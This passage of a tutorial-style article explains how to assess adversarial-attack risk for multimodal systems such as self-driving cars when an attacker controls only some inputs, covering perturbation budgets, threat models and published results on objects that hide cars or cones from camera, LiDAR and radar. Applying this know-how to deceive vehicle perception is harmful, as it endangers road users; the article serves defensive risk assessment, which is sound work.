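# Adversarial attacks on multimodal systems when the attacker controls only some inputs: how to assess the risk

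## What it means to control only some of a model's inputs

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes its output wrong. Early research mostly studied image classifiers and attackers who could alter every pixel. Many systems now take several kinds of input, and an attacker can often change only some of them. For instance, a sticker on a road sign changes what a car's camera records but barely affects its radar readings. Anyone who deploys such a system has to judge how much risk this partial control poses.

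### Models with several inputs

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, or modality. A self-driving car is the standard example. Its cameras record colour, texture and lane markings in fine detail. Its LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distances all around the car and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar returns far fewer points, but it measures range and speed directly and keeps working in darkness, glare, rain and fog (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*). Text and sound are modalities too, and *SoundBreak* (2026) examines models that take audio, video and language together.

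Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. Early fusion joins raw or barely processed inputs. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, describes a common version for radar and camera in which a calibration matrix assigns each radar point a position in the camera image, and the network receives the image and points as one input. Late fusion keeps the modalities apart until near the output, then joins predictions or high-level features, for example by averaging one score from each sensor. Many current systems use mid-level fusion, in which a separate network turns each modality into features (numbers that summarise what matters for the task) and further layers process the merged features. For cars, the merging often happens on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the vehicle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook,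 says the field relies heavily on this grid.

Studies label types of fusion differently. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) counts merging features as early fusion, while Zhou and colleagues would call it mid-level, so it helps to check where in the network the merging happens before comparing two results.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example for a classifier $f$ is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that is close to an input $x$ with true label $y$, but for which $f(x') \neq y$. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that the image format can store. They observed that an ordinary digital image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range,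 so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes.

Some researchers count an altered input as adversarial if the prediction changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$, while others compare the prediction with the altered input's true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that these definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the change is small. They diverge when the model makes many mistakes on clean data.

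"Close" needs a measure. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm fixes how to measure it. The $\ell_p$ norm of a change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |\delta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows towards infinity, it becomes the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one number. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, one each from camera, LiDAR and radar. The change $(3, -4, 0)$ has $\ell_\infty$ size 4 and $\ell_2$ size 5. The change $(4, 4, 4)$ also has $\ell_\infty$ size 4, but its $\ell_2$ size is about 6.9. An $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore limits each number separately, while an $\ell_2$ budget limits them jointly, so an attacker who uses more of it on the camera has less left for the radar.

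The choice of norm affects how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker controls only some of the inputs. Suppose the toy car computes the score $2c - l + 2r$ from its camera, LiDAR and radar readings, and reports an obstacle when the score is positive. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, an attacker who controls all three sensors can move every reading by 0.1 in the harmful direction and lower the score by $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.5$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the same attacker can lower it by at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} = 0.3$. An attacker who controls only the camera can lower the score by 0.2 under either budget. Losing the other two sensors therefore shrinks the maximum reduction by 60 per cent in the $\ell_\infty$ case and by a third in the $\ell_2$ case. In general, a budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can shift a linear score by at most $\varepsilon$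 times the $\ell_q$ norm of the weights, where the dual exponent $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $q = 2$ for $\ell_2$.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ version of this sum to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Their linear classifier for handwritten threes and sevens misclassified 1.6 per cent of clean images and 99 per cent of attacked images, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances to be vulnerable in the same way.

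### What the attacker knows, and how an attack runs

Attackers also differ in what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests assume more knowledge than most real attackers have, but NIST justifies them as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker's knowledge is separate from their control over inputs. Someone may know every weight in a car's network and still be able to alter only the camera image.

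The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established. They begin with a set $S$ of allowed changes, such as all changes within the budget, and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the truth. The attacker wants the change in $S$ that makes the loss largest. PGD approaches it by repeating one update:

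$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back into the allowed set if the step went outside it. (The sign belongs to the $\ell_\infty$ version, in which every number moves by the same amount, up or down.)

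Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find the worst change to a deep network's input. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, more damaging points might exist. PGD can therefore prove that an adversarial example exists, but it cannot rule one out.

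### Full, partial and single-modality access

Write the input of a model with $k$ modalities as $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_k)$. A full-access attack may change all of it. A partial-access attack may change only some of the modalities, or only some of the numbers within them, and a single-modality attack changes exactly one modality. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, give the formal definition for an attack on modality $i$:

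$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\, y\big),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other modalities, which stay as the sensors recorded them. They average the resulting loss over the data and compare it with the loss on clean inputs. The difference measures how sensitive the model is to the worst case on that one modality.

The loss still depends on the clean modalities, so the most damaging change to a camera image can vary with what the LiDAR returned at that moment. Not every single-modality study computes the maximum harm. Zhou and colleagues feed their models an altered camera image with the true radar points, or the reverse, but their camera alterations are blurs and lens distortions of fixed strength. They measure the harm from those disturbances, and a change optimised against the model could do more.

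Now string all the input's numbers together into one long vector with $n$ entries, of which modality $i$ supplies $d$. A single-modality attack leaves the other $n - d$ entries at zero change. The changes that remain form a $d$-dimensional subspace $V$ of the input space, the controlled subspace, and the attack becomes an ordinary one with a single extra condition:

$$\max_{\delta \in V,\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big).$$

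In the toy car, $V$ is a line if the attacker controls only the camera, and a plane if the attacker controls both the camera and the radar. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) points out that this form covers both attacks on a subset of modalities and attacks on a small number of input values, which had been studied separately.

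The best-known attack of the second sort is in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which limits how many pixels can change but not by how much. In the paper's example of a three-pixel image, an attacker who can change one pixel searches three perpendicular lines through the original image, and changing two pixels lets the attacker search three planes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing one pixel was enough to change the label of 22.6 to 35.2 per cent of images, depending on the network. On ImageNet, with images scaled to 227 by 227 pixels, it was enough for 16 per cent. An attacker who controls a sensor has less freedom, because the sensor determines which subspace they can search, while a one-pixel attacker can choose the most useful line for each image.

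The directions in $V$ need not correspond to individual pixels, because $d$ is the number of independent ways the attacker can change the input. An attacker who can only brighten or darken a whole picture uniformly changes every pixel, but only along a single direction, so $d = 1$.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) defines the fooling rate of a subspace $V$ as the share of test data that a move of size $\varepsilon$ within $V$ can carry across the decision boundary. When $V$ is the whole input space, this is the full-access rate. Adding directions to $V$ only gives the attacker more options, so the full-access rate is an upper bound on every partial-access rate for the same model, norm and budget. This bound applies to the best possible attacks, and measured PGD results can violate it slightly if the full-access run searches badly. It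 is harder to say how far below the bound a given attacker falls, although Godfrey and colleagues found a simple rule for randomly drawn subspaces in terms of $d/n$, the ratio of the subspace's dimension to that of the input space.

### Two opposing intuitions

Cheng and colleagues note that engineers widely regard fusion as a defence because clean inputs should outweigh a corrupted one. For example, if the camera image shows an empty road while LiDAR and radar both detect a truck, the car should brake. Yang and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis, that a model with one corrupted and two clean modalities would at least do better than a model with only the corrupted one.

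Others hold that a model is as weak as its weakest input. Cheng and colleagues argue that false information from the camera spreads through the layers, contaminates the fused features and so reaches the output. One input does tend to be weaker than the rest. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the same attack does quite different amounts of damage depending on which modality's features it targets.

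The voting argument can fail when a model averages its sensors' scores, because an average, unlike a majority vote, does not limit how much one sensor can contribute. Suppose a late-fusion model averages one score per sensor and reports a truck when the average is positive. If LiDAR and radar each give +2 but an attacker pushes the camera's score down to −5, the average is −1/3 and the model misses the truck. The weakest-input argument can also fail, because a model that gives the camera very little weight will lose little when the camera fails, however easily an attacker can manipulate the camera. Both arguments therefore depend on how far an attacker can move one modality's features and how much weight the model puts on them. Based on the evidence so far, NIST concludes that redundancy across modalities does not necessarily protect a model against an attack on one of them.

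### Two ways of counting success

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, but researchers count it in two ways. Godfrey and colleagues count all errors, including those on inputs that the model misclassified before anyone touched them. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on target recognition in radar images, counts only newly caused errors:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{\text{inputs right before the attack and wrong under it}}{\text{inputs right before the attack}}.$$

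It calls this quantity the "fooling rate" and lists "attack success rate" and "error rate" as other names for it, so readers can't tell from the name alone which convention a study follows.

If the attack leaves already misclassified inputs wrong, and the model's accuracy on clean data is $a$, the all-errors rate is

$$R_{\text{all}} = 1 - a\,(1 - R_{\text{new}}).$$

Godfrey and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier that was right on 72.84 per cent of clean validation images and a digit classifier that was right on 98.95 per cent. If every wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, an attack that changes nothing would score 27 per cent against the ImageNet classifier and 1 per cent against the digit classifier. An attack that spoils half of the correct answers would score 64 and 51 per cent, although $R_{\text{new}}$ is 50 per cent for both.

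*SoK* (2024), a framework for studying what attackers know, criticises the all-errors rate, which includes errors the model would make without an attack, because it gives attacks a higher score when the model was already poor. It proposes using the score on unaltered inputs as a baseline. The problem is acute for multimodal systems because a fusion model is usually more accurate on clean data than a single-sensor model. By the all-errors count, it can therefore appear more robust even if the attack overturns the same share of correct answers in both. Counting only new errors removes that advantage but introduces a subtler bias. Each model is then tested on a different set of inputs, and the more accurate model's set includes hard cases that a small perturbation may turn into errors.

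Readers can compare the two rates only if they know the clean accuracy on the same test inputs, which lets them convert one rate into the other with the formula above. A shared convention is not enough by itself, because success rates also depend on the threat model. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, warns against setting success rates from different papers side by side unless their threat models match. Object detectors need another measure because a scene with many objects has no single right answer. Zhou and colleagues report the fall in mean average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and no formula converts that fall into a success rate.

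## Setting out which inputs an attacker can reach and how far each can be changed

To assess a partial-access attack, a defender has to specify the controlled subspace $V$ and the budget $\varepsilon$. A threat model is a written description of both. For a multimodal system, it needs a separate entry for each input, because an attacker may be able to change one input freely and have no access to another.

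Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, write their threat model this way. They treat each modality $m_i$ as a list of basic elements, such as pixels, 3D points or audio frames, and let the attacker add, delete or modify at most $r_i$ of them. The attacker can then produce any combination of allowed changes:

$$S(M, R) = S(m_1, r_1) \times S(m_2, r_2) \times \cdots \times S(m_T, r_T).$$

Setting $r_i = 0$ means the attacker cannot change modality $i$, so in a single-modality attack every cap but one is zero. Justifying the value chosen for each cap is the hard part.

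### Four questions about each input

The first step is to establish who can change the input. Someone at the roadside can alter the scene with a sticker or an odd object, without touching the car. Someone with the right equipment can aim light, sound or radio waves at a sensor. An intruder on the car's internal network can rewrite readings after the sensor has produced them, and a company that supplies data to the car, such as a map, can falsify it at the source. The survey *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) sorted 48 studies of attacks on driving perception. In 41 of them, the attack altered raw sensor input, while only six involved attacks at the fusion stage. Camera attacks mostly worked through the scene, while attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly interfered with the sensor.

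The next step is to set out what the attacker knows. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, and that attacks on LiDAR and radar usually assumed full knowledge of the system. This is partly because cameras are much easier to experiment on, so it does not show that an outsider cannot attack LiDAR. For a car on general sale, it is safer to assume the attacker has full knowledge. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that an attacker can buy or rent the same model and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot, and that some driving software is open source.

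The third question is how large a change can pass unnoticed, which depends on who or what is checking. The last is whether the attacker sees the clean inputs. An intruder who reads the camera feed can fit the change to each frame, but somebody who leaves an object in the road has to prepare it in advance, without knowing exactly what the sensors will record. Cao and colleagues found that objects prepared without allowing for changes of viewpoint escaped detection about 80 per cent of the time when the car approached from varying positions. Preparing them for many viewpoints raised that to about 96 per cent. Not seeing the clean input is therefore only a small handicap when the attacker can study the road beforehand.

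The table below gives answers to the four questions for the running example, a car with camera, LiDAR and radar, and adds a map from an outside company. The entries for the internal network and the map are illustrative, and a real assessment would replace them with facts about the particular car.

| Input | How the attacker reaches it | What to assume they know | Change that can pass unnoticed | Sight of the clean input |
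|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sticker or altered object in the scene | Perhaps only how the car reacts | Any colours, within an area that looks like wear or decoration | Not live, but can photograph the road beforehand |
| LiDAR | Laser aimed at the sensor | The perception network | A limited number of false points within a narrow angle | Not live, but can scan the road with a similar sensor |
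| Radar | Radio signal aimed at the sensor | The perception network and the radar's signal | A false or missing echo that resembles ordinary clutter | Not live |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar together | One kind of object in the scene | The perception network | An object that looks ordinary to passers-by | Not live, but can record or simulate the road |
| Any sensor's data | Intrusion into the car's internal network | The data format, perhaps the perception network | Any readings that pass the car's plausibility checks | Yes, on every link they can read |
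| Map | The company that supplies it | Its own data | Errors no larger than the map's usual ones | Yes for the map, no for the sensors |

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, describes laser attacks on LiDAR that make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. The attacker can inject only so many points, over a narrow range of angles, and faking an object closer than five metres to a modern sensor remains difficult. But a false vehicle at medium range can still cause an emergency stop if it appears to move, because the car's software may predict that it is about to cross the car's path. The attacker then has to keep up the deception over many frames, so an input's entry should also record how long the attacker can control it.

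### When one object reaches several sensors

The fourth row of the table conflicts with the common assumption that an attacker cannot fool every sensor in a fusion system at once, because sensors that watch the same scene are linked through it. Yang and colleagues justified studying attacks on one modality at a time by observing that several modalities do not usually fail together, particularly when nothing links the physical sensors. Khan and colleagues found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as a remedy without testing it.

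Cao and colleagues tested the assumption on camera and LiDAR. They slightly altered the shape of an ordinary object, which changes both the camera image and the points that the LiDAR returns. They attacked four pairings of a camera network with a LiDAR network, drawn from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. They inserted a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car into 100 recorded road scenes in which the networks always detected the unaltered object. In most tests, they placed the altered object seven metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. They counted an attack as a success only if both networks missed the object, since no rule for combining their detections could then recover it.

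When each surface point could move at most 2 cm along each axis, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of scenes, depending on the object and the pairing. Random dents of about the same average size succeeded in 8 per cent, so the attack's success came from the choice of shape. In a survey of 105 people, respondents generally found the altered cones as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones.

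The physical tests were more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a LiDAR past a printed cube, and the network detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. They lost access to the car before they could test the camera, so they built a miniature road. There, a real camera and LiDAR both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, although the system had detected the ordinary cone at 19. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. Nobody in the study drove a complete self-driving car at the object. All the systems combined their detections by fixed rules, so the results do not show how a learned fusion network would respond. Cao and colleagues reported in a later poster that they had informed 31 companies, of which 18 had replied by January 2022.

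Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) added radar in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. They assumed an attacker who knows the perception system but never sees the victim's sensor data, and who prepares with simulated or similar recordings instead. The goal was to hide a car from an approaching test vehicle that carried all three sensors. The test was strict for the attacker because the system detected the car if any one sensor did.

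On clean runs, LiDAR detected the car in 97 per cent of frames, the camera in 99 per cent and radar in all of them. With two small objects of the same type added, the rate fell to 4 per cent for LiDAR, 7 per cent for the camera and zero for radar, and the attack hid the car from all three sensors in 90 per cent of frames. Detection partly recovered at close range, with at least one sensor finding the car in 24 per cent of frames between ten and five metres. Zhu and colleagues argue that these detections are too few and too late to help, because tracking software discards objects that appear in only a few frames. When they passed the recorded detections to Apollo's planning software, it stopped eight metres short of the car in the clean case and collided with it under attack, at both test sites.

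These figures also show where the independence assumption fails. If the sensors' errors on clean data were independent, LiDAR and camera would both miss the car in $0.03 \times 0.01$ of frames, or about one in 3,300. With the objects present, the same calculation for all three sensors gives $0.96 \times 0.93 \times 1.00$, or 89 per cent, close to the 90 per cent observed. The sensors still err more or less independently in that case, but the objects raise all three error rates together. A risk estimate that multiplies failure rates from clean driving omits this common cause.

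A sensor the attacker can't reach can still do a great deal to protect the system. Zhu and colleagues also ran tests on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar, where their objects hid the car from all three sensors 94 per cent of the time. They compared this with an earlier attack designed for camera and LiDAR, which cut the camera's detection rate to 1 per cent and LiDAR's to 51 per cent but left radar's at 100 per cent, so it never succeeded under the any-sensor rule. Under that rule, however, an attacker who wants the car to brake for a false obstacle needs to fool only one sensor. A majority vote guards against that, but fails if a single object can mislead two of the three sensors.

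Shared objects deserve their own entry in a threat model because their controlled subspace has an unusual shape. Suppose the attacker can adjust $m$ features of an object's form, listed in a vector $s$. For small adjustments the input changes by roughly

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} J_{\text{camera}} \\ J_{\text{LiDAR}} \end{pmatrix} s,$$

where each matrix $J$ records how a sensor's readings respond to each adjustment. The subspace $V$ stretches across both modalities but has at most $m$ dimensions. An attacker with a shared object reaches more sensors than one with a sticker, yet has less freedom than an intruder who can write the camera and LiDAR data separately.

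### When an outside organisation supplies some of the features

An attacker can also have partial access to a system without sensors, such as one that uses vertical federated learning. In this setup, several organisations hold different facts about the same people and want a joint prediction without pooling their raw data. A bank might know an applicant's repayments, while a shop knows their purchases. Each organisation, called a client, runs its own network on its data and sends the output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to a central server. The server's network combines the embeddings into a prediction, such as whether to grant a loan.

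Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who can read and change messages between the server and a limited number of clients. The attacker doesn't know the server's network or the other clients' embeddings, but sees the server's answers to up to 2,000 queries per case. A dishonest client could change its own embedding just as freely.

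The experiments used six datasets, each divided among six to ten clients, and the attacker controlled two connections by default. Depending on the dataset, the attack forced a chosen answer in 38 to 99 per cent of cases and stopped the system from giving a particular answer in 41 to 99 per cent. Success also depended heavily on which two connections the attacker controlled. With seven clients there are 21 possible pairs, and Yao and colleagues let the attacker switch between them, record the results and concentrate on the most promising. This brought the success rate close to that of the best pair. Having many combinations gave little protection, since the method still beat random choice with 3,276 of them.

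If a threat model allows the attacker any two clients out of seven, the relevant figure is the success rate for the most damaging pair, because an average over pairs describes an attacker who never learns which pairs work best. An attacker may need only one client. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work by Pang, Yuan and Wang in which changes to a single client's features controlled the result whatever the other clients supplied.

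### Why budgets do not share a unit

Each reachable input, once listed, needs a limit on how much the attacker can change it, in units that suit the input. For images, the limit applies to the change in each pixel's brightness. For LiDAR, it may apply to how far points move or how many the attacker adds. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, reports that success generally rises with the number of adversarial points. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so its limit is usually a number of replaced words. Some attacks need a limit measured in time. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles, lists one called DejaVu that puts the inputs of a fusion system out of sync.

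Single studies often mix these units. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 8/256 to video frames, 0.8 to sound (which their models received as a table of frequencies over time) and one replaced word per sentence to text. The sound limit is numerically 26 times the video limit, but the two can't be meaningfully compared without the range of the sound values. Even equal limits can allow very different changes. In their driving experiment, Yang and colleagues set 16/256 for all three inputs, a camera image and two depth maps. That is a faint change of shade in the image, but it would be an error of five metres in a depth map if the map's scale ran from 0 to 80 metres.

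The same difficulty affects conclusions about which modality is safer. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) lets text attacks change at most 10 per cent of the words or word fragments, and sound attacks change the signal by at most 0.01 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The text attacks succeeded noticeably less often than image attacks, while sound attacks did about as well. The paper attributes the success with sound to the signal being continuous, which gives the attacker finer control. That is plausible, but the limit on text may also have been tighter than the limit on sound, and the text attack used a different algorithm.

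Nor can a single overall budget replace the separate ones without an exchange rate between them. Suppose an attacker may change ten pixels and add five LiDAR points. A joint limit of 15 elements would also permit 15 added points and no changed pixels, which this attacker cannot manage. Wang and colleagues make the general point that separate limits on each modality do not combine into one $\ell_p$ ball, the set of changes that a single budget allows, and they found that defences built for a single budget gave weaker guarantees as a result. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is an exception, since it already limits each number separately. There, dividing each modality's change by its own budget turns the separate limits into one:

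$$\max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|_\infty}{\varepsilon_i} \le 1.$$

This puts the modalities on a common scale, but only after somebody has chosen each $\varepsilon_i$.

### Three ways to choose a budget

Physical limits give the budget the clearest meaning because they describe what an attacker can or cannot do. One such limit is the number of points that a laser can inject. Another is timing. Zhu and colleagues note that some radio attacks on radar need synchronisation to within a nanosecond. It often helps to limit the change to the physical object instead of the changes to the sensor readings. Cao and colleagues' 2 cm limit applies to the object's shape, so one budget covers both the camera and the LiDAR, and there is no need to decide how many grey levels equal one moved point. Physical limits depend on equipment, however. Zhang and colleagues caution that researchers have shown LiDAR spoofing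 to work only on certain hardware and that newer sensors resist it better. An attacker's equipment may also improve.

A budget based on detectability depends on who or what observes the input. People can judge a traffic cone, as in Cao and colleagues' survey, but nobody watches a driverless car's point cloud. For readings that only software examines, Zhang and colleagues' scale for the intensity of an error is more useful. Its lowest level covers errors that are invisible or look like ordinary faults, so a defender could set the budget from the sensor's fault records. The size of a change can also be a poor guide to whether people will notice an attack. Zhu and colleagues disguised their objects as advertising on the target car, so few people would question them even though they were in plain sight.

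The third method limits each change to a fixed fraction of the signal's range. Yao and colleagues let the attacker change each number in an embedding by at most $\beta(u - l)$, where $u$ and $l$ are the largest and smallest values on the connections under attack, and $\beta$ represents the tolerance of a simple detector that flags unusually large values. A fraction has no unit, which makes comparisons easy, but the size of the allowed change depends on which range is chosen. If one client's numbers run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, a shared range with $\beta = 0.3$ lets the attacker move the second client's numbers by 30. A separate range for each client would limit that to 0.3.

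A limit on how far an attacker can change an input should state whether it applies before or after processing steps such as rescaling. *SoundBreak* limits the change to the raw sound wave, then divides the altered recording by its loudest value so that it fits between −1 and 1. The same permitted change is therefore larger in a quiet recording than in a loud one by the time it reaches the model.

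*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* avoids mixed units by altering encoded features instead of raw inputs, and it divides the budget among modalities according to how vulnerable each one is. This makes sense for producing strong attacks to train against, but using it to find the most vulnerable modality would be circular. A limit on features also does not correspond to anything a person at the roadside can do.

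### How rescaling changes which input looks weakest

Take the toy car again, with its score of $2c - l + 2r$. Suppose $l$ is the distance to the nearest surface in tens of metres, and an attacker may change any one reading by 0.1. Rewriting the distance in another unit changes the weight on it to match, so the car behaves exactly as before. The apparent danger from each single-modality attack does not stay the same:

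| Unit for the LiDAR distance | Weight on LiDAR | What a change of 0.1 means | Largest fall in score: camera | Radar | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.1 | 10 centimetres | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 10 metres | 1 | 1 metre | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 metres | 10 | 10 metres | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

LiDAR looks almost immune in the first row and five times as vulnerable as the camera in the last. A joint $\ell_2$ budget also distorts a full-access test, because the attacker puts most of it into the inputs with the largest weights. Measured by squared length, the best attack puts 11 per cent of its budget into LiDAR when the unit is 10 metres and 93 per cent when it is 100 metres.

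Stating the limit as a physical distance removes the problem. If the attacker can shift the LiDAR distance by at most three metres, the score falls by at most 0.3 in every row. A limit set as a fixed fraction of the sensor's range is also unaffected by the change of unit, but it grows with the range. Ten per cent of a 100-metre range is 10 metres, which lowers the score by 1.0. With a 200-metre range, the same 10 per cent lowers it by 2.0, although the attacker has gained no new ability.

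Any single budget is partly a judgement, so it helps to measure success at several. For the cone and the newest pair of Apollo networks, Cao and colleagues' success rate fell from 100 per cent at 2 cm to 93 per cent at 1 cm and 76 per cent at half a centimetre, so the attack would still be dangerous if the true budget were a quarter of the 2 cm assumed. Yao and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ above 0.3 made almost no difference on their dataset, so a defender there gains little by settling whether the true limit is 0.3 or 0.5. The effort is better spent on inputs where success rises steeply near the chosen budget, because a small error about the attacker's reach can change the assessment from low risk to high.

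## Running a full-access test and scaling the result down

After working out which inputs an attacker can change and by how much, a defender needs to estimate how often an attack within those limits would succeed. Standard attacks change every input, so the full-access success rate is the easiest to measure, but it can greatly overstate the risk from an attacker who can change only a few. Godfrey and colleagues found a way to scale it down. In their example, a model takes 500 numbers as input, and an attacker can probably change only 50 of them. The defender runs the full-access attack at a reduced budget and uses the resulting success rate as the estimate for the weaker attacker.

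### Attacks in random subspaces

The evidence comes from three image classifiers of increasing size. The smallest classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, where each image consists of 784 numbers. The second, a ResNet9, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, with 91.72 per cent accuracy on clean validation images. The largest, a ResNet50, classifies ImageNet photographs of 150,528 numbers each.

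For each image, Godfrey and colleagues drew a random subspace $V$ with $d$ dimensions, ran 16 steps of PGD inside it, and recorded whether the model's final answer was wrong. In most runs, $V$ consisted of $d$ randomly chosen pixel values, and the attack changed only those. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the attacker might control only one of them. Because each image had its own random subspace, the success rate describes a typical subspace.

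They repeated this over a grid of budgets and dimensions, both spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 32 values of each and tested each of the 1,024 combinations on the whole validation set. ImageNet attacks take far more computing, so for ImageNet they used eight values of each and a random 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The main experiments used $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets.

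On MNIST, Godfrey and colleagues also tried subspaces that point in arbitrary directions, so that moving along one direction changes many pixels together. The results under an $\ell_2$ budget were similar, which suggests that the findings don't depend on the attacker controlling whole pixel values. These runs had error bars from five passes over the data. The other experiments lack them because a coding error kept the program from reshuffling the subspaces among the images on each pass. Godfrey and colleagues expect that the missing error bars would be small, given how closely their curves agree.

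### One curve for every attacker

For each dimension $d$, the experiment gives a curve of success against budget. An attacker with fewer dimensions needs a larger budget to do the same damage, so the curves for small $d$ lie further to the right. Their shapes, however, are nearly the same. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied each $\ell_\infty$ budget by $d/n$, where $n$ is the dimension of the whole input, the curves almost coincided. For $\ell_2$ budgets, the multiplier that worked was $\sqrt{d/n}$. Both are cases of one formula:

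$$\text{success}(d, \varepsilon) \approx g\!\left(\varepsilon \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}\right),$$

where $q$ is the dual exponent, 1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2 for $\ell_2$. The function $g$ increases with its argument and depends on the model, the data and the norm. Godfrey and colleagues did not try to find an expression for it, and a defender can do without one. If the attacker controls everything, then $d = n$, the multiplier is 1 and the formula reduces to $g(\varepsilon)$, so $g$ is just the full-access curve. The quantity in the outer brackets can be thought of as the attacker's effective budget. (Anyone who consults the paper should take the formula from its experimental results, because the version in the introduction has a misprint that would scale the budget in the wrong direction.)

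Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the dimensions. That figure reflects the budgets in the experiment as well as the models. The formula has no special point at 10 per cent, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a safety threshold. Suppose a model's full-access curve under $\ell_\infty$ stays near 100 per cent for every budget down to 0.01 and then drops. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lose access to nine tenths of the dimensions before success starts to fall, but with a budget of 0.01, any loss of access lowers success immediately.

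Changing a small share of the input can be enough in other settings. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* cites a black-box attack called SimBA that fools ImageNet classifiers more than 98.6 per cent of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates, about 1.1 per cent of the total.

### Why the rule holds for a linear classifier

The rule follows from a short calculation for a linear classifier, which computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and reports its sign. Let $w_V$ be the weights on the attacker's $d$ inputs. By the dual-norm rule given earlier, a change of size $\varepsilon$ to those inputs alone can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon \|w_V\|_q$.

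To change the decision, the attacker has to bring the score to zero. The smallest change that does so is the margin within $V$:

$$\min_{\delta \in V} \big\{ \|\delta\|_p : f(x + \delta) = 0 \big\} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w_V\|_q}.$$

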